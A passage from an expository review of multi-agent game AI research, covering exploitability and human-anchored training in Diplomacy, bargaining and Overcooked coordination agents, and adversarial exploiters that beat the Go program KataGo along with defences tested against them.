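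Gray and colleagues measure exploitability by how much one player can gain against six copies of the agent, an approach also used in six-player poker. This shows whether the policy is stable, not whether it is safe, but the argument about adaptation requires only stability. If most players use a policy and nobody can gain by playing differently, they have no reason to abandon it.

In the first of two tests, SearchBot's developers wanted to train an exploiter against it, but SearchBot took at least a minute over each turn, which was far too slow for training. They trained a faster network to imitate SearchBot and exploited that instead. The exploiter scored at least 42% against six copies of the imitation, which left each copy with less than 10% on average. Against six copies of the blueprint, an exploiter scored at least 54%.

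The imitation is a weaker player than SearchBot, and Gray and colleagues consider SearchBot almost certainly far less exploitable. That is a reasonable inference, but it rests on tests of the imitation, not of SearchBot itself. Searching on every turn evidently doesn't make an agent safe from exploitation. DORA also searches on every turn, and when Bakhtin and colleagues later trained exploiters directly against it, the kind of exploiter that Gray and colleagues had used won 77% of its two-player games.

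In the second test, Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who had finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, played 35 games against six copies of each of three agents. They averaged 39.1% against DipNet, an earlier imitation of human players, 22.5% against the blueprint, and 5.7% against SearchBot.

The experts had not found a profitable way to play against SearchBot, but they had only 35 games. DORA's results also show that an outsider can do badly among six copies of an agent merely because the copies cooperate well with one another, so DORA would look very hard to exploit if judged by this test alone.

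Gray and colleagues also built an agent that plays a best response to the blueprint for one turn, without calculating an equilibrium. Against six copies of the blueprint, it scored 69.3%, while SearchBot scored 52.7%. But it scored only 11.1% against six SearchBots, while one SearchBot scored 17.2% against six copies of the best-response agent. Counter-strategies in two-player poker showed the same trade-off.

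### Self-play with a penalty for leaving human habits

SearchBot used human data but did not improve it through self-play. Starting self-play from a human-trained network helps, but the agent may still drift away from human play as training continues. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept it close by adding a penalty to the payoff. In outline, the method works as follows:

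1. Train a network to imitate human players. Its policy $\tau$, the anchor, stays fixed from then on.
2. On each turn of self-play, estimate the expected score $Q(a)$ of each candidate action $a$ against the other players' policies so far.
3. For each player, choose the policy $\pi$ that has the highest expected score after subtracting a penalty for differing from the anchor.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, play according to the result, and train the value and proposal networks on it, as in DORA.

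The quantity that each player maximises in step 3 is

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\pi$ from $\tau$. It is zero when the two policies are identical and becomes large when the agent favours actions that humans rarely take. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much this matters. Ignoring an extra smoothing term that fades as the calculation proceeds, the best policy is

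$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

As $\lambda$ approaches zero, even a tiny difference in expected score outweighs the anchor, so the agent chooses the action with the highest expected score and the method becomes ordinary self-play. As $\lambda$ grows large, the exponential approaches 1 for every action, and the agent copies humans, including their mistakes.

The two neighbours planning a joint attack show what happens in between. Suppose that humans let the western player attack in 90% of such positions, and that each neighbour gets 1 point if their orders match and nothing otherwise. Let $\lambda$ be 0.1. At first, neither player knows what the other will do, so both arrangements have the same expected score and the formula gives the human policy, 90% west. Each player now expects 0.9 points from the western arrangement and 0.1 from the eastern one. The formula then gives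 odds of $9e^{8}$ to 1 for west, or about 27,000 to 1, and the players coordinate almost perfectly on the human habit. With no penalty, chance would break the initial tie and decide which arrangement they learned.

If $\lambda$ were 10, they would instead stay close to the human frequencies and fail to match about 17% of the time. A small weight also has a drawback, because at 0.1 the eastern arrangement would sustain itself too if both players had already settled on it. The penalty mainly affects which equilibrium the players reach, as the reference policy did in Leal's poker experiments.

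The penalty also limits how much a player gives up by respecting human habits. A player who always chooses action $a$ incurs a penalty of at most $\lambda\log(1/\tau(a))$, so at an equilibrium of the penalised game, nobody can gain more than this by switching to $a$. If humans choose an action one time in a thousand and $\lambda$ is 0.01, the limit is about 7 percentage points of score, according to that turn's estimates.

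Bakhtin and colleagues found that a single weight was not ideal. Their agent, Diplodocus, models the other players with a range of weights, some high and some low, but chooses its own orders with a weight of only 0.0001 after the first turn. It therefore models the others as playing in a fairly human way, while it plays almost entirely for score. This is close to a best response to human players, except that it models them as playing more sensibly than a pure imitation network would predict. Restricted Nash response has a similar purpose in poker.

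### The 200-game tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. The "High" version trained with larger weights on the penalty than the "Low" version. The tournament also included DORA, retrained for the event, and BRBot, an approximate best response to a policy that imitates humans. Each of the four agents played 50 games, each against six humans. The players knew that one of the seven was a program but not which one. The organisers paid them by the hour rather than by result, to discourage collusion.

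| Agent | Average score | Standard error | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 3 | 32 |

The ranks come from a rating system that adjusts for the strength of the opponents and the power each player controlled, and they cover everyone who played at least five games. Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the error margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus beats the best humans or is clearly better than BRBot. A 4-point gap between two scores that each have a standard error of 4 could easily be chance. DORA's 14-point deficit is much harder to explain by chance. The tournament is therefore good evidence for using human data, but weak evidence for combining it with equilibrium search instead of a simple best response.

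Diplodocus's lead over BRBot was wider in games among programs, at 28% or 29% to 18%. However, most of the other programs in that test used versions of the same penalty method, which may have favored Diplodocus.

Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which agent had played them. Each named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to work with, but they disagreed sharply about the details. One called Diplodocus-Low exceptional, and another called it very weak. All three thought poorly of DORA, saying that it picked fights with too many neighbours and misjudged what humans would do, which fits the idea that its habits were incompatible with human play. They also saw tactical blunders, so DORA probably struggled with humans because of both incompatible habits and ordinary weakness, although weakness alone can't explain its results against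 other programs.

Later Diplomacy agents have kept the human anchor. Cicero, which plays the version with messages, scored over twice the human average in an online league and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game, according to *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to choose orders one unit at a time, with an equilibrium policy anchored to DipNet as its target. The model scored 23.0% in a population of five agents playing without messages, compared with 20.8% for Cicero, 6.6% for a self-play agent that had started from human data without a penalty, and 5.7% for DORA.

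All five agents in that comparison chose their orders without searching, although Cicero normally searches. DipLLM also won more than one seventh of its games against six Cicero agents that did search. Xu and colleagues evaluated DipLLM in games among programs, so their results add little evidence about how well the method works with people.

### Tuning an agent to present human habits

An agent anchored to past games may be learning the customs of one community at one time. If those customs change, or the agent moves to another community, its forecasts will be wrong. By this argument, Diplodocus has adapted to the people who play Diplomacy now rather than solved the game.

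An agent trained without human data is no more neutral than one trained with it. DORA adapted to the habits of its own copies, and a second run of the same program did not share those habits. When several equilibria are possible, an agent has to settle on one, and it can't work out from the rules which one the other players will use. Records of human play contain at least some information about that.

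An anchored agent can also depart from ordinary human play. With a weight of 0.0001, an advantage of one percentage point multiplies an action's odds by $e^{100}$, so Diplodocus will readily choose an action that humans hardly ever take, provided it is among the agent's candidates. One of the expert reviewers noticed moves that were stronger than a human would make. Dharna and colleagues also report that Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, thought Diplodocus had found strategies that experienced humans avoid and said it gave him ideas for his own games. He co-authored the Cicero paper, so he is not a neutral observer, but his account is an example of human habits beginning to change.

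The anchor is more restrictive when Diplodocus predicts how other people will play, because it keeps those predictions fairly close to the recorded games. A designer can update the predictions by training on newer games, as long as customs change slowly enough for new records to accumulate.

The reply is weaker against players who adapt to the agent. The tournament could not test this, because its players didn't know which opponent was the program. Bakhtin and colleagues chose anonymity partly because the humans might otherwise have joined forces to eliminate the program. One expert thought that Diplodocus-Low changed alliances at quite predictable times, and that a player could exploit this. Diplodocus would face a much harder test than the one it passed if it played a series of games against people who could identify it and had time to study it.

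### Bargaining without human records

An agent can also try to work out during the game what sort of player it is facing. Li, Lanctot and colleagues trained bargaining agents to do this without human data in *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023). In their game, Deal or No Deal, two players divide five to seven items. Each player values the whole pool at 10 points but doesn't know what the individual items are worth to the other. They take turns making offers, up to ten in all, and both get nothing if they don't agree.

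During training, the agent builds a library of policies by repeatedly learning a strong reply to a mixture of the policies already in it and adding that reply. When negotiating, it can assume the other player is using one of these policies. It uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of which one as offers come in, and searches for the best reply.

Li and colleagues recruited 346 people to bargain for real money, either with one another or with one of five agents. The table gives the average points per game:

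| Agent | Agent's points | Human's points | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play agent | 6.50 | 5.86 | 6.18 |
| First competitive agent | 5.49 | 5.14 | 5.30 |
| Second competitive agent | 5.54 | 6.00 | 5.76 |
| Cooperative agent | 6.17 | 6.71 | 6.44 |
| Fair agent | 5.98 | 7.39 | 6.69 |

Two humans bargaining together averaged 6.93 points each. Li and colleagues had used tournaments among the agents to pick the last four from a large set trained with the library method. The competitive ones earned the most for themselves in those tournaments but the least with humans. As in Diplomacy, success among agents of the same kind was a poor predictor of success with people.

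The agent trained by ordinary self-play, without the library, earned more for itself than any other agent. Its lead over the fair agent is within the statistical uncertainty, but it clearly did not fail with humans as DORA had. This is probably because an offer in this game means the same thing to everyone. Two strangers can agree on a division without shared habits about who attacks and who supports, so the agent has fewer private conventions to learn in self-play.

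The choice between the self-play agent and the fair one depends on whose payoff the designer cares about. The fair agent earned half a point less than the self-play agent, but its human partner earned 1.5 points more. Exploitability doesn't capture this difference because it measures only what a player could gain for themselves. In a general-sum game, an agent can also be judged by how much the other player earns.

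## Overcooked: when the other player is a partner

The players in Deal or No Deal both wanted an agreement but competed over how to divide the items. In a common-payoff game, the players always receive the same reward, so they have nothing to compete over. The most harmful partner possible is then a saboteur who lowers its own reward as much as the agent's. Preparing for saboteurs teaches an agent little about working with other partners.

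Much of the research on such games uses a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, introduced it as a test of coordination. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, which earns the team 20 points. In one of the five kitchens, Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone. If $u(x,y)$ is the shared reward when the agent plays $x$ and its partner plays $y$, a partner who stands still ensures that

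$$\min_y u(x,y) = 0 \quad \text{for every } x.$$

In a kitchen that needs both cooks, an excellent cook scores no better with the worst possible partner than an agent that never moves. If one cook can do every job, some policies have a better worst case than others, but an agent trained to maximize its worst-case score would learn to work alone.

The measure of exploitability used in six-player poker, how much a player can gain by deviating alone, is no more useful here. If two agents cook perfectly together, neither can gain by deviating alone, but either may still fail with an unfamiliar partner.

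### Two conventions that fail when mixed

In the Coordination Ring kitchen, the cooks move around a ring-shaped corridor and get in each other's way if they go in opposite directions. In the simplified version below, each cook picks a direction, and the partner can also choose to block the corridor. The numbers are the reward both cooks receive.

| | Partner goes clockwise | Partner goes anticlockwise | Partner blocks |
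|---|---|---|---|
| Agent goes clockwise | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Agent goes anticlockwise | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Both players going clockwise is an equilibrium, as is both going anticlockwise, and either gives the maximum score of 1. But an agent trained in a run that settled on clockwise scores 0 with a partner from a run that settled on anticlockwise. If each run is equally likely to settle on either direction, agents average 1 with copies of themselves and 0.5 in cross-play, which pairs agents from separate runs.

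A partner's mistakes also matter more when the reward is shared. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small games. In the zero-sum game, the agent plans for the worst and expects 3 points, but gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the common-payoff game, the agent expects 8 points because it relies on the human to choose well, but gets 1 when the human makes a mistake.

### Self-play agents with human partners

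To test self-play agents with human-like partners, Carroll and colleagues recorded 12 to 17 games played by pairs of people in each kitchen. They split the recordings in half and trained one network on each half to imitate the players. They then trained a new agent with one imitator as its partner, and used the other imitator, which that agent had not trained with, in place of a human in the tests.

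Agents trained by self-play scored very well with copies of themselves, but when paired with the stand-in, they struggled to match even a plain imitator's score. Agents trained in a population of three struggled with the stand-in too. The agent trained with an imitator did much better. The stand-in was a weaker cook than the self-play agents' usual partner, so some of their drop in score was unavoidable. But they also scored far lower than an agent trained with the stand-in itself, so the partner's weakness can't explain the whole drop.

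The agents' habits explain much of the rest. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one. When a human filled the bottom pot, the agent waited for the human to deliver a soup from the top one. In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents usually kept to one direction for each part of the job and repeatedly collided with the human until the human gave way. The agent trained with an imitator kept to the shorter route when carrying a plate to collect soup, but tended to follow the human's choice of route when carrying onions.

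This comparison favoured the agent that trained with an imitator, because the stand-in was also an imitator. In a fairer test, 60 people each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent that had trained with an imitator scored higher than both self-play methods in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, for example by keeping out of a corner that the agent always walked through.

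The human results also leave out 41 games. In many of these, the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see what would make it fail. With the uncooperative players included, the advantage over ordinary self-play narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

### Hanabi and other-play

Hanabi players can see one another's cards but not their own, and they can give only a limited number of hints. Carroll and colleagues cite agents that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable. The code works between agents that learned it together, but a human would not understand it.

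Other-play, a training method from 2020, prevents some codes of this kind. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) classes it among methods that randomise features of a game that can change without affecting how it works. Colours in Hanabi are such a feature. If training keeps relabelling the colours separately for each player, "red" can't acquire a private meaning, and the agents have to find a way of playing that doesn't depend on the labels.

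This works only if a good policy of that kind exists. The two directions in the table are equivalent, so two strangers still have an even chance of matching after the directions are relabelled. It also doesn't help when conventions differ in more than their labels, such as whether the cooks carry onions around a counter or pass them over it.

### Partners that only pretend to be incompatible

An agent can also learn to cope with unfamiliar conventions by training with partners who use many different ones. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) builds such a set one partner at a time. Each new partner has to score well with a copy of itself and badly with the partners already in the set.

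Partners can learn to recognise strangers and sabotage them, which Sarkar and colleagues call a handshake. One cook might put a plate in an odd place at the start of the game. Its copy picks the plate up, and the two then cook normally. If a stranger leaves the plate there, the first cook stops cooperating. The cook and the stranger then seem to have different conventions, even if they cook in exactly the same way after a successful handshake.

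CoMeDi is designed to discourage agents from sabotaging the game after a failed handshake. It starts some training games with a random mixture of moves from familiar and unfamiliar pairings, then switches without warning to ordinary self-play, so an agent that starts sabotaging may lower its own score.

They then trained an agent on the resulting set of conventions and tested it with 25 people in Coordination Ring. It averaged 3.68, compared with 2.48 for a version without the protection against handshakes and 2.08 for ordinary self-play. People who played with an expert human averaged 3.25. Of the eight conventions in the set, the ordinary self-play convention was most often the closest match for 20 of the 25 participants. The self-play agent still did worst, probably because nobody kept to one convention throughout and the agent could not handle the departures.

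CoMeDi does not always prevent sabotage. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, ran it in Cramped Room, the smallest kitchen. The agents scored 220 with their own copies but 2 with each other, because they blocked the plates to stop the other cook from finishing a soup. Agents trained with the paper's own method scored 240 in both cases. This kitchen evidently has few truly incompatible conventions, and a low cross-play score can be misleading if nobody looks at how the agents played.

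### The worst partner who still tries to succeed

Lauffer and colleagues keep the search for damaging partners but require the partner to be rational, by which they mean that its policy must be a best response to at least one policy the agent could have used. If $R$ is the set of such partners, the agent's goal becomes

$$\max_x \min_{y \in R} u(x,y).$$

In the ring example, this rules out a partner who blocks the corridor, because going in either direction would earn more whatever the agent did. The worst rational partner goes in the direction the agent is less likely to choose. An agent that always goes clockwise can then earn as little as 0, while one that picks each direction half the time is guaranteed 0.5 on average.

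In a zero-sum game, the restriction changes nothing, because the opponent who harms the agent most also earns the most for itself and so is already a best response. Ordinary exploitability is therefore a special case of this standard.

Half a point is a poor result when the agent would score 1 with a familiar partner, but in a longer game it can watch what its partner does. Suppose the cooks play ten rounds and the partner always goes the same way. An agent that guesses in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move averages 9.5 points out of 10. But if both players copy and they start in opposite directions, they swap every round and never match. One of them has to lead, so an adaptable agent needs to be able to lead as well as copy.

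Finding rational but damaging partners is harder than finding saboteurs. Rational policy gradient, the method that Lauffer and colleagues developed, splits the job between two learners:

1. The adversary, which will play with the agent under test, trains only to earn as much as it can with a special training partner called a manipulator.
2. The manipulator chooses how to play so that the adversary, by learning to cooperate with it, picks up habits that clash with the agent's. To do this, it calculates how its own behaviour will affect the adversary's next learning step.
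3. The adversary also does a small part of its training with the agent itself, with a reward for cooperating.
4. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator and pair the adversary with the agent.

The third step matters because the definition of rationality does not rule out handshakes. A partner who cooperates after a handshake and sabotages anyone who fails it is a best response to an agent that always completes the handshake, if the handshake does not reduce the reward. Training with the actual agent gives the adversary a reason to cooperate with that agent too. Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that the method always produces rational partners.

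In Cramped Room, the method found a partner with whom a self-play agent averaged a score of 4.6, less than a quarter of a soup per game. With a copy of itself, the agent averaged 240, or 12 soups. The agent had learned that the cooks pass each other clockwise, and this partner went anticlockwise.

A second test used a game in which two players collect red and green coins and score when they meet and produce the same colour. Neither player could see the other's position. The rational adversary in the last column of the table searched for a partner that another agent could do well with but the agent under test would do badly with. The gap between those two scores is the agent's regret.

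| Training method | Score at the end of training | Score with an unrestricted adversary | Score with a rational adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Against rational partners that minimise its score | 0.65 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Against rational partners that maximise its regret | 0.93 | 0 | 0.84 |

The unrestricted adversary collected no coins, so every agent scored zero and the test could not distinguish between them. The rational adversary exposed a serious weakness in the self-play agent that the other two agents mostly lacked. A different rational adversary, which tried only to minimise the score, did not find this weakness, and the self-play agent scored 0.96 when paired with that adversary. As in competitive games, failing to find a weakness is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

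Lauffer and colleagues also used the method to train agents for several Overcooked kitchens. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, these agents did almost perfectly with nearly any partner, while two groups of self-play agents that differed only in how much randomness the training encouraged could not work together at all. All the partners in these tests were programs.

### Searching among plausible partners

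*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang et al., 2025) prevents sabotage by limiting what the adversary can choose. The researchers first record 100,000 games between simulated partners who cooperate, then train a generative model, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a partner that behaves like those in the recordings. The adversary can pick the numbers but cannot change the model.

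Their method, GOAT, trains the adversary to pick partners that maximise the agent's regret:

$$u(y,y) - u(x,y).$$

The first term is what the partner scores with a copy of itself, and the second is what it scores with the agent. A partner that does nothing scores zero on both terms, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing it. When the adversary's only objective was to minimise the agent's score, it mostly chose poor partners, including one that stood still in a corner.

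Regret alone would reward a partner who uses a handshake, because such a partner scores well with its own copy and badly with strangers. GOAT therefore also needs the generative model, and it relies on the recordings containing no such partners.

Chaudhary and colleagues had 40 people play one round with each of six methods. The comparison with GAMMA, the previous best method, is the most informative because it uses the same kind of generative model as GOAT but draws partners from it at random, while GOAT searches for difficult ones. GOAT scored 38% higher than GAMMA in a kitchen where the cooks could make soup from onions or tomatoes. In Counter Circuit, a simpler kitchen, the difference was not significant, perhaps because both methods were close to the best possible score.

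The 38% gain is less certain than the reported p-values suggest. One is below $10^{-180}$, which is not credible for 40 people playing one round with each agent. The calculation may have treated many observations from the same game as independent.

The same study included Carroll and colleagues' method of training with an imitator of human players. GOAT outscored it in both kitchens without using any human data. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues had considered whether their imitator helped only because it was more erratic than a self-play agent and so exposed the agent training with it to more situations. They thought this unlikely, but GOAT's results suggest that enough variety among simulated partners can make up for a lack of human data.

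### Partners who want something else

A human partner may also care about things other than the score. Yu and colleagues designed a kitchen in which onion soup was the most efficient choice but tomato soup also earned points. Agents trained with a pool of self-play partners learned to make only onion soup. When a partner started a tomato soup, the agents often added onions and spoiled it.

Yu and colleagues therefore gave each simulated training partner a hidden reward for particular events, such as picking up a tomato or serving a soup, and trained an agent with a varied selection of these partners. With a scripted partner who only put tomatoes in pots, this agent scored 278, while agents trained with three earlier methods scored between 16 and 23. In a study with 60 volunteers, people who played freely preferred it to the other agents. When they tried to maximize their score, it did significantly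 better than the others in the hardest of three onion-only kitchens and about the same in the remaining two. Learning to work with partners who prefer tomatoes also seemed to do little harm to its play with people who didn't. When people in the tomato kitchen chose to make onion soup, the agent scored 340, compared with 325 to 344 for the others.

### New partners in new kitchens

Most of these agents trained in the same kitchen where the researchers tested them. Carroll and colleagues suggested that self-play across many kitchens might force agents to learn more general ways of cooperating, and a method called CEC later tried this with some success. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested CEC agents in a simple game where two players have to meet at one of two goals. The agents did well with new goal positions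 but less well with new partners, so varied surroundings had not stopped them from forming private conventions.

The paper's own method, CECP, varies both the partners and the kitchens. It first trains several self-play agents across thousands of randomly generated kitchens and saves copies from early, middle and late in their training, so that the copies differ in skill. A new agent then trains with these copies as partners across the same range of kitchens. It also must predict what the kitchen will look like after each step, which requires it to anticipate its partner's moves. In the goal game, CECP scored about twice as much as CEC when both the partner and the goal positions were new.

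In Overcooked, 73 people each played 200 time steps with each of six agents in one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. CECP's average score was significantly higher than each of the other five agents' in both kitchens, and people rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. CECP and CEC had never trained in either kitchen, while the other four methods had trained agents specifically for each one. Zhang and colleagues did not include GOAT or rational policy gradient, which search for difficult partners, so nobody yet knows how CECP compares with them.

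CECP's training partners were no more varied than those of the older methods, measured by how differently they acted in the same situation. Its advantage probably came from the range of kitchens and from learning to recognize what kind of partner it had. In one situation, the agent held an onion and could add it to a pot that needed one more or to a nearer pot that needed two. It preferred the nearer pot when its partner was skilled and would probably bring the last onion. With a beginner, it preferred to fill the first pot so that at least one soup would start cooking.

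### Choosing which partners to prepare for

Rational policy gradient and GOAT still optimise for the worst case, but over a smaller set of partners. GOAT also measures harm by regret instead of score. The other methods maximise an average. Carroll and colleagues average over an imitator's behaviour, Yu and colleagues over partners with different hidden rewards, and Zhang and colleagues over partners and kitchens.

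With a partner, a designer can no longer optimize for the worst case without knowing anything about the other player, because the designer has to decide which partners to consider. If the designer considers only rational partners, the set includes some who follow conventions no human would adopt, and leaves out a beginner whose mistakes are not a best response to anything. Which partners count as rational also depends on what the designer thinks they want. Yu and colleagues prove that any fixed policy, even a saboteur's, is part of an equilibrium for some hidden reward, so requiring partners to be rational excludes none of them unless the designer also makes assumptions about their goals.

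A restricted worst case still requires less knowledge than an average, because the designer needs to know which partners are possible but not how common they are. Suppose that 90% of people go clockwise in the ring example and the cooks play only one round. An agent that always goes clockwise averages 0.9 but earns nothing with the other 10%. An agent that picks at random averages 0.5 with everybody. The first is clearly better if a failure only loses a bowl of soup, but the second may be better if failing with a few people would do serious harm.

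Neither restricted set protects against people like those in the 2019 study who deliberately got in the agent's way. They apparently wanted to see how the agent would fail, so the game no longer had a common payoff. A designer who expects such people has to put saboteurs back into the set, and can protect the agent only in kitchens where it can cook without help.

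## Go: superhuman programs that lose to weak players

The designer of a Go program can aim to make it safe against every opponent, whereas the designer of a cooking agent has to decide which partners to prepare for. Go is a two-player zero-sum game with no hidden information, so it has an equilibrium policy that never randomises. Under the usual scoring, which rules out draws, that policy would win at least half its games against any opponent if the players alternated colours.

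KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by self-play and is far better than any human at ordinary Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a trained exploiter that beat KataGo in 97% of games, even though the exploiter loses to amateurs.

### Training an exploiter against KataGo

KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates each player's chance of winning. Before each move, the program searches possible continuations. A visit is roughly one position examined during this search. Without search, KataGo plays about as well as one of the top 100 players in Europe. With 4,096 visits a move, it is much stronger than the best humans.

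The exploiter could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's internal weights. Wang and colleagues trained it much as KataGo itself was trained, with three changes:

1. The exploiter played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves.
2. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A self-play program uses its own network for this, which makes sense only if the opponent is a copy.
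3. It first played early versions of KataGo, then moved on to later versions and to versions that searched more as it began to win.

Without the third change, the exploiter might have lost every game and learned very little, as happened to Timbers and colleagues' exploiter in chess.

A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first exploiter won by tricking KataGo into passing while KataGo was behind under the strict scoring rules that computer programs use. After the equivalent of 20 days of training on one graphics processor, about 0.13% of what KataGo's training had taken, the exploiter won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that played without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the exploiter lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

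The researchers repeated the training against the patched KataGo and got a second exploiter that used a different method. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo didn't search and 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 visits a move. Against the unpatched program with 4,096 visits, it won 97.3%. It still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million, which takes over an hour a move on high-end home hardware.

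If the exploiter played both colours equally often, the break-even win rate was 50%. Its 97% win rate then means that KataGo's exploitability was at least 47 percentage points, compared with 50 for a program that resigned every game.

This exploiter took 2,223 GPU-days to train. Wang and colleagues put that at 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Some of the same researchers later put it at 10%, because they used a higher estimate of KataGo's training computation.

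### The ring that KataGo misjudges

The empty points next to a connected group of stones are the group's liberties. A player captures the group by filling the last of them. The second exploiter usually wins as follows:

1. It places a small group of stones where KataGo is likely to surround it.
2. KataGo surrounds the group, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The exploiter surrounds the ring from the outside.
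4. It fills the ring's last liberties and captures the whole ring, which is big enough to decide the game.

An amateur would see that KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it. But KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the ring is captured.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, has offered an explanation in comments on two forum posts. Under *Go has been un-solved*, he suggested that the network judges whether a group is safe with a shortcut that passes information about liberties from stone to stone. He estimated that such a shortcut would work in over 99.9% of cases, so training did little to push the network toward a more accurate method. Under *Beyond the Board*, he added that rings are too rare in self-play for the network to learn them well. Self-play tends to remove weaknesses that the program's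 copies run into, but KataGo's copies seldom make rings and haven't learned to aim for them.

### Does strong play become transitive?

The second exploiter is a poor Go player. It played over 2,300 games on a public server, which ranked it at around 17 kyu, the level of a novice. A member of the research team who was new to Go also beat it. In all these games it wrongly predicted that its opponents would play like KataGo, but Wang and colleagues doubt that more accurate predictions would have helped it much.

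A novice can therefore beat the exploiter, the exploiter beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the novice. Wang and colleagues contrast this cycle with a 2020 argument by Czarnecki and colleagues that real-world games such as Go become more transitive as skill increases. If so, self-play might cycle through strategies early in training, but a program as strong as KataGo should beat nearly every weaker player.

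The exploiter shows that this claim doesn't hold for all possible opponents. It may still be roughly true of players who have learned Go well in the ordinary way, since the exploiter isn't one of them. But good players can learn the exploiter's method too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied its games and then won over 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without a computer's help. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, and a professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Top professionals would presumably beat Pelrine, and KataGo beats them, so there is probably a cycle among strong players as well.

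This also limits what ratings can show, because a single number per player can't represent a cycle. KataGo's training site rates the program's networks by their games against each other, and it uses a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects. But these games can't reveal the weakness if none of the networks plays to build rings. Matches among poker programs also failed to reveal large weaknesses.

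### Three defences

In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from positions where a ring was already forming. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the exploiter won very few games against the new networks. Wang and colleagues then trained the exploiter for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence for longer and tried two others, training new exploiters against the defended program in each case. The table gives their results and those from 2023. It shows each exploiter's total training as a percentage of the defended program's, counting the training of any earlier exploiter it started from.

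| Defended program | Exploiter's method | Exploiter's cost | Exploiter's win rate (KataGo or other program's visits a move) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | Ring | 10% | 97% (4,096), 72% (10 million) |
| KataGo, May 2023, hand-made positions | Ring | 13% | 47% (4,096) |
| KataGo, December 2023, hand-made positions | Ring | 13% | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) |
| KataGo, December 2023, hand-made positions | Gift | 6% | 91% (512) |
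| KataGo, May 2024, hand-made positions | Ring | 9% | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last exploiter in the series | 26% | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained exploiter | 5% | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 467% | 78% (65,536) |

By May 2024, KataGo had trained on hand-made ring positions for 17 months, but an exploiter still beat it. This exploiter was developed from the May 2023 one with about 290 GPU-days of additional training. In the same year, KataGo trained for roughly 15,600 more GPU-days, although most of that was ordinary self-play.

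The "gift" exploiter, whose attack doesn't involve rings, sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones, in a line of play that relies on taking one back. The recapture would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid, so stones of the exploiter's that had seemed lost are safe. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions didn't change when he changed the rule. He thinks the network has overgeneralised, since the rule almost never matters and the same shape is usually harmless.

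#### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against an exploiter and training the exploiter against the improved KataGo. In each defensive round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest exploiter and the rest against itself. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat the original exploiter and the eight later ones it had trained against. But the last exploiter, which it had not trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits.

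They also trained another exploiter, starting from an early version of the 2023 exploiter that had not yet learned to make rings. It found its own ring attack and won 81% of games when the defended program used 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The nine rounds therefore gave some protection against new attacks when the program searched enough.

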